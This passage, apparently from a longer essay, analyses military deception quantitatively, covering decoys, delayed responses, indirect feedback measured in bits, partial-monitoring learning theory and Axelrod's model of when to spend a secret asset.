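The defender may pay heavily for that hour. Suppose a real launcher stays in one place for three hours on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. After an extra delay of *t* hours, the share still there is

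e^(−t/3)

With a one-hour delay, the defender therefore misses 28% of the launchers it would otherwise have hit. If its software finds 90 such launchers and 10 decoys, the defender gives up hitting about 25 launchers to obscure its reaction to the 10 decoys.

Random delays hide the cause better, because the attacker cannot tell which event prompted a strike. But if the delay varies evenly between zero and twelve hours, about three-quarters of the real launchers will have left before the strike. Few commanders would accept that against targets that move. A defender loses much less by delaying when the target is a bridge or a bunker, or when the decision is where to station a brigade for the month.

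The target can also sometimes respond to a deception it doesn't believe, for example by shelling a suspected dummy, and sometimes hold fire on something it believes is real. Both make the attacker more likely to act on a false signal. Shelling suspected dummies wastes ammunition, though cheap drones have made this more affordable, and holding fire leaves real weapons free to fire.

#### Protecting collection plans

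The Germans would have revealed less through the questions they gave Popov if they had asked for sketches of ten American harbours instead of one. A service can hide its real interests by also asking about places that do not matter. It can also fly its drones on routes that include empty forest, or photograph a whole region on a fixed schedule.

Every unnecessary question uses a spy's time and may expose the spy. If half of all drone flights are decoys, the defender needs twice as many drones or must accept half the coverage. Using satellites this way takes fewer extra resources because they pass over anyway, but a picture of empty forest still uses camera time, and a person or program has to process it.

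A service can also tell each spy only what they need to know. This limits what one double agent can give away, but spies who do not know why a question matters may overlook the answer. The Germans would have learned less from Popov's sketches if he had not known which details they needed.

#### Checking by other means

In 1917, the British tried to make the Turks expect a landing in northern Syria. They set up camps on Cyprus, transmitted large amounts of false radio traffic, openly loaded soldiers and horses in port and negotiated for large quantities of food. Handel reports that the Turks sent a reconnaissance mission over the island, which apparently found no threat. That one flight was enough to defeat the deception, even though several kinds of false evidence all pointed to a landing.

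A check like this works only if the deceiver does not control it. The men who parachuted in to look for Scherhorn could not provide a reliable check once they were captured, and German analysts who compared Garbo's reports with those of Brutus were comparing two agents run by MI5. Two image models trained on the same pictures have a milder form of this weakness, because the same dummy may fool both. A radar image or a person on the ground would fail for different reasons than a photograph.

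Defenders can also record how far they trust each source. Masterman says the Germans often passed on agents' reports without grading them. He used this to argue for keeping the weaker agents at work, since even a poor agent could confirm a detail or add to the confusion. A commander who receives an ungraded label from a recognition model likewise can't tell how far to trust it. Grading takes little effort, but a cautious grade also makes people slower to act on a true report.

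Slowness is the main drawback of checking too. If the defender with 90 real launchers and 10 decoys took an hour to check each of them, it would again lose about 25 real targets. If it instead checked only the 20 sites that look suspicious, and these included 8 of the decoys and 12 real launchers, it would lose only three or four real targets and could expose 8 of the 10 decoys. But the attacker can respond by making the decoys look less suspicious. The attacker may also notice the check, as anyone on Cyprus might have noticed a Turkish aircraft overhead.

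## How much an indirect signal is worth

An attacker gets some evidence of whether a deception worked when an aircraft is sent to check on a decoy, a brigade moves, or an assessment leaks. Probability theory can measure how much evidence each signal provides, and therefore how many signals would replace a query. The probabilities in the comparison below are invented, because an attacker would rarely know the real ones.

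### Likelihood ratios

Suppose the decoys are meant to draw the rival's troops north. In any given week, troops move north 60% of the time if the deception has worked and 30% of the time if it has failed, since the rival also moves troops for other reasons. The planners begin by thinking success and failure equally likely. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which one observation should change their minds:

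P(W | e) / P(F | e) = [P(W) / P(F)] × [P(e | W) / P(e | F)]

P means probability, W means that the deception worked, F means that it failed, e is what the planners observed, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the odds of success after the observation, and the first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the deception worked than if it failed.

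For a troop movement, the likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. One sighting turns even odds into 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. Five independent sightings double the odds five times, to 32 to 1, or 97%.

However, even if the deception has worked, troops would move in all of the next five weeks only about 8% of the time. A week without movement has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.7 and would lower the planners' confidence from 50% to 36%. On average, a successful deception would produce three weeks with a movement and two without, which would leave their confidence at 72%, only a little higher than after the first sighting.

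Suppose the planners can intercept an assessment that is correct 95% of the time, whether the deception succeeded or failed. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so a single message identifying the launchers as real raises the planners' confidence that the deception worked from 50% to 95%.

### Bits per signal

A likelihood ratio describes one observation after it arrives. To compare two channels in advance, the planners need an average over everything each channel might show them. Mutual information provides it:

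I(D; E) = Σ P(d, e) × log₂ [P(d, e) / (P(d) × P(e))]

D is the result of the deception, and d is one possible result, "worked" or "failed". E is what the planners observe, and e is one possible observation. P(d, e) is the probability that d and e both occur, while P(d) and P(e) are their separate probabilities. Σ means the sum over every combination of result and observation. The logarithm is to base 2, which gives the answer in bits. One bit is the information in a completely reliable answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand.

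For the troop movements, the probabilities of the four combinations are:

| | Troops move | No movement |
|---|---|---|
| Deception worked | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Deception failed | 0.15 | 0.35 |

Taken row by row, the four terms of the sum are 0.125, −0.092, −0.088 and 0.122, and they add up to about 0.067 bits. The planners would therefore need about 15 weekly observations to collect one bit. The intercepted assessment provides about 0.71 bits, more than ten times as much as a week of watching troops.

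Later observations partly repeat what earlier ones showed, so planners who correctly weighed 15 weeks of observations would still reach the right conclusion only about 89% of the time. They would need about 28 weeks to match the 95% reliability of one intercepted message.

### Replacing 150 queries

An attack that needs 150 one-bit answers, roughly the lowest average Yang and colleagues reported, would require at least 150 × 15 = 2,250 troop observations, or about 43 years at one a week. With intercepted assessments, it would require about 210 messages, or four years at the same rate. Direct queries at one a second would take two and a half minutes.

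The 43-year estimate assumes that each of the 150 answers is worth a full bit, which is true only if yes and no are equally likely. Yang and colleagues' attack also uses confidence scores, so it gets more information from each query than this comparison assumes. A more efficient attack would take less time. Liu and colleagues reported a median of 39 queries for their label-only attack, which would correspond to about 11 years.

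The 43-year estimate is too optimistic for other reasons. It assumes that the rival's software would stay the same throughout, and it accepts answers that are less than 95% reliable. If the planners wanted 95% reliability, they would need 28 weeks for each answer and about 81 years in all.

They also have to know the two percentages, and deceivers usually find baselines like the 30% hard to measure. If troops actually move in 45% of weeks without any deception, five sightings in a row justify only 81% confidence instead of 97%. Each observation then provides about 0.016 bits, so gathering one bit takes about 61 weeks instead of 15.

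### Reports from a common source

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only when the observations are independent, meaning that if the planners already knew whether the deception had worked, one observation wouldn't help them predict another. If five informants all heard about a troop movement from the same railway clerk, their reports aren't independent. The five reports count as only one, and the planners should be at 67%, not 97%.

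Partial copying does nearly as much damage. Suppose a second informant repeats the first one's report 80% of the time and makes his own observation the other 20%. If the first reported a movement, the second will report it too 92% of the time if the deception worked and 86% of the time if it failed. The second report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.07 and raises the planners' confidence from 67% to 68%, whereas an independent report would have raised it to 80%.

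Weekly observations of the same troops can have this weakness too. If the rival sends a brigade north for a month-long exercise and the planners record it as a new movement every week, they count one decision four times.

### Confirming a deception and improving one

Waiting 43 years would be impractical, but deceivers in the Second World War made good use of evidence that arrived slowly. Mostly, they had already built the deception and wanted to know whether the enemy believed it. The answer to that yes-or-no question is worth at most one bit, and a single good intercept can nearly provide it. Someone who is improving a deception by trial and error has to answer a new question after every change.

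In the study by Daniel and colleagues, William Reese used a simple game to show how valuable the answer to that question can be. An attacker signals where it will strike, honestly or falsely, and a defender decides whether to believe the signal. The defender gains 1 point for meeting an honestly signalled attack, loses 3 if the attacker surprises it, and gains 3 if it sees through a lie and prepares an ambush. Reese chose 3 from the low end of a range suggested by past battles. If both sides play optimally, the attacker lies 40% of the time and gains an average of 0.6 points a round.

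Reese then gave the attacker feedback, so it would learn of an ambush in time to avoid it. He modeled this by cutting the defender's gain from seeing through a lie from 3 points to 1. The attacker could now lie half the time and gain 1 point a round, up from 0.6.

This feedback never fails, but the game can also be used to value less reliable signals. Suppose the attacker calls off its attack whenever the signal suggests that the lie has failed, and the defender then gains 1 point. With an intercepted assessment that is right 95% of the time, the attacker gains about 0.92 points a round, nearly as much as with perfect feedback. One week of watching for troop movements adds nothing to the original 0.6. Calling off the attack after every quiet week would waste 40% of the lies that had worked, so the attacker does better to ignore this signal, even though it carries some information.

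Improving a deception is harder partly because one version often works only slightly better than another. Suppose one decoy design fools the rival 50% of the time and another 60%. If the planners could see each result directly, they would need about 130 trials of each design to have a 95% chance of picking the better one. With the intercepted assessments, they would need about 165. With only troop movements to go on, they would need about 1,500, because troops would move in 45% of weeks with the first design and 48% with the second, a difference of three points instead of ten.

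In the same study, Paul Moose calls this kind of learning "probing the channel". One side takes an action, watches the response, and infers what reached the other side's decision makers. The more random the response, the more probes are needed, and each one takes time. Probing fails if the other side changes faster than the deceiver can measure it. Moose therefore expected it to work in stable periods, such as a long peace or a settled conflict, and to fail in a crisis. A deceiver may learn how a rival reacts in peacetime but need that knowledge after the rival has begun to behave differently.

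Moose also argued that a deceiver should keep false messages rarer than the honest errors in the same channel, so that they do not stand out. If one in ten of a spy's reports is normally wrong, a double agent who reports weekly can send about five false reports a year. At that rate, even 150 trials with perfect answers would take 29 years.

Reese accepted that checking and correcting messages slows communication, but he thought the delay was tolerable in deception because deceivers send few messages anyway. That is reasonable for a deceiver who has weeks to tell one story, but not for one who wants to compare hundreds of versions.

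### Partial monitoring

Partial monitoring is a general theory in machine learning of how to learn by trial when the learner never directly sees how well it has done. In each round, the learner chooses an action and the environment produces an outcome. Together, these determine a loss and a feedback symbol. The learner sees only the symbol, though it knows beforehand which loss and symbol each combination produces. Researchers measure its performance by regret, which is its total loss minus the total loss from using the best single action in every round.

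*Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter that can label a message "spam" or "not spam", or answer "don't know" and incur a loss *c* to learn which it is.

| Filter's choice | Loss if spam | Loss if not spam | Symbol if spam | Symbol if not spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Spam" | 0 | 1 | A | A |
| "Not spam" | 1 | 0 | A | A |
| "Don't know" | *c* | *c* | A | B |

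The first two choices always produce symbol A, so a filter that had only those two could never learn which was better. The third choice makes learning possible because its symbol depends on the message.

The general condition for learning is global observability. For every pair of actions *a* and *b*, there must be a rule *w* that satisfies the following equation for every outcome *o*:

L(a, o) − L(b, o) = Σ w(k, Φ(k, o))

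L(a, o) is the loss from action *a* when the outcome is *o*, and Φ(k, o) is the symbol that action *k* would produce. The rule *w* assigns a number to each pair of action and symbol, and the sum runs over all available actions. The condition means the learner can calculate the difference in loss between any two actions from symbols it can see. In the spam example, the loss from "spam" minus the loss from "not spam" is −1 for spam and +1 for an ordinary message. The rule can assign −1 to symbol A and +1 to symbol B after "don't know", and zero to every other pair.

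Local observability is a stricter condition. In the standard case, it requires the learner to be able to compare two neighbouring actions using only the symbols those two produce. Two actions are neighbours if they are equally good at the point where the best choice switches from one to the other. Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013) showed in *Partial monitoring* that nearly every game with a finite number of actions and outcomes falls into one of four classes, and Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the proof.

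| Class | Condition | How regret grows over T rounds | Increase in regret if T is 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is always best | No regret | None |
| Easy | Locally observable | √T | About 32 times |
| Hard | Globally but not locally observable | T^(2/3) | 100 times |
| Hopeless | Not globally observable | T | 1,000 times |

In the easy and hard classes, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the learner eventually does almost as well as if it had known the best action from the start. In the hopeless class, the average regret may never shrink towards zero, however long the learner plays.

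Whether the spam filter's problem is hard or easy depends on *c*, the number of points it loses by asking. If *c* is above one half, the problem is hard, because always guessing the more common kind of message loses at most half a point a round on average. Asking is then useful only for the information it gives, and every question adds to the filter's loss. A rough calculation explains the power of two-thirds. Asking *n* questions adds a loss proportional to *n*. The error that remains in the filter's estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and over T rounds it adds a loss of about T/√n. The two losses balance when *n* is about T^(2/3), or 100 questions in 1,000 rounds. If *c* is above zero but no more than one half, asking is sometimes the best choice even apart from the information it gives, and the problem is easy.

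Many practical problems have this structure. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that can answer a question with a cheap language model or pay for a better one. If it always uses the cheap model, it gets no information about which answers were wrong. The paper's method lets a learner use background information, such as the wording of the question, and still achieve the best possible growth rates with a practical amount of computing.

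Feedback can also be informative most of the time and still leave a problem hopeless. Bartók and colleagues give an example with two actions and six outcomes. The first action loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 points depending on the outcome, and the second loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. The learner can tell the first four outcomes apart, but the fifth and sixth produce the same symbol. Suppose the first outcome occurs 40% of the time and the shared symbol appears the other 60%. If the symbol always stands for the fifth outcome, the first action is better by 0.2 points a round on average. If it always stands for the sixth, the second action is better by 1 point. The learner sees the same feedback in both cases, so it can never find out which action is better.

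Planners who do not know the baseline have the same difficulty. If troops move north in 45% of weeks, the decoys may be working half the time with a baseline of 30%, or never working with a baseline of 45%. Observing more weeks would make the 45% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right. The planners could find out by removing the decoys for a while and counting how often troops still moved north. Like pressing the "don't know" button, this would require a sacrifice but provide information that the other weeks cannot.

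The learner in the theory has an easier task than a deceiver facing a real rival. The standard results assume either that outcomes follow fixed probabilities or that an opponent chooses them without reacting to the learner's actions. An intelligence service that discovers a decoy and retrains its software is reacting to the deceiver's actions. The theory also assumes that the learner knows the table of losses and symbols in advance, whereas a deceiver has to guess what each sign means.

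### Saving an asset until the stakes are high

In partial monitoring, a mistake adds to the learner's losses but does not stop it from trying again. A failed deception, however, may expose the method, and so may a successful one once the target works out what happened. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) asked when a government should risk an asset such as a double agent, a broken code or a secret weapon, and when it should save the asset for something more important.

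His answer was to set a threshold and wait until the stakes reach it. He illustrated this with a dice game in which the roll represents the stakes and waiting for a better roll costs money. On average, a player would gain $7 by using the asset on every roll and $8.25 by waiting for a three or higher, but would lose $3 by waiting for a six.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, developed the model for secret ways into a rival's computers and compared them to double agents. They describe an asset by its stealth, the chance that it survives until the next period if its owner uses it, and its persistence, the chance that it survives if its owner does not. The value of the asset is

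v = qg / [1 − wp + qw(p − s)]

where *q* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *g* is the average gain when they do, *p* is persistence and *s* is stealth. The discount *w* is how much a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain now.

Suppose *w* is 0.9 and a double agent has a 95% chance of lasting another year if left alone, but a 30% chance if the deceiver uses him for a major lie. Each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. A deceiver who uses the agent every year can expect a total value of about 14. One who waits until the stakes are at least 16 can expect about 24, although the wait will average three years. Holding out for 32 lowers the value to 22, because the agent may not last that long. High persistence, low stealth and rare but very large stakes all make it worth waiting longer.

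The same reasoning counts against improving a deception by trial and error, since each trial uses the deception. If each trial has a 1% chance of exposing the method, the method has a 22% chance of staying secret through 150 trials. At 5% per trial, the chance of staying secret falls to about 1 in 2,200. An attacker can avoid this risk by testing versions on a private copy of a model instead of showing each one to the rival.

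Waiting to use an asset makes sense only if the asset will last. In Axelrod and Iliev's calculations, an owner whose asset has a persistence of 10% should use it at once, even when the stakes are low. Their example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. It relied on four software flaws that others might have found and fixed at any time, and its makers apparently used it as soon as they could. A decoy that exploits a weakness in one version of a recognition model may be equally short-lived. If there is a 30% chance each month of an update that removes the weakness, the decoy has about a 1% chance of lasting a year. A deceiver would do better to use such a decoy early, but could hold a trusted double agent in reserve for years.

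The model leaves out the chance that an early trial will reveal that the method does not work. In the model, a deceiver who uses a method early gains only what is at stake at the time. A deceiver with an untested method might therefore accept some risk of exposure to run a small trial, especially if failure at the decisive moment would be disastrous.

Axelrod also warned that those who try to predict an opponent may be most overconfident just when the stakes become large, because an opponent with an asset to protect has good reason to behave predictably until then. The warning also applies to a deceiver's feedback. A rival that discovers its assessments are being intercepted can let accurate ones through for months and falsify only those that matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the rival has done this and will claim to believe in the launchers in every message it sends on the eve of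 the attack. One such message then raises the planners' confidence from 50% to 87% instead of 95%. A second raises it to 90%, but further messages from the same channel cannot raise it any higher.
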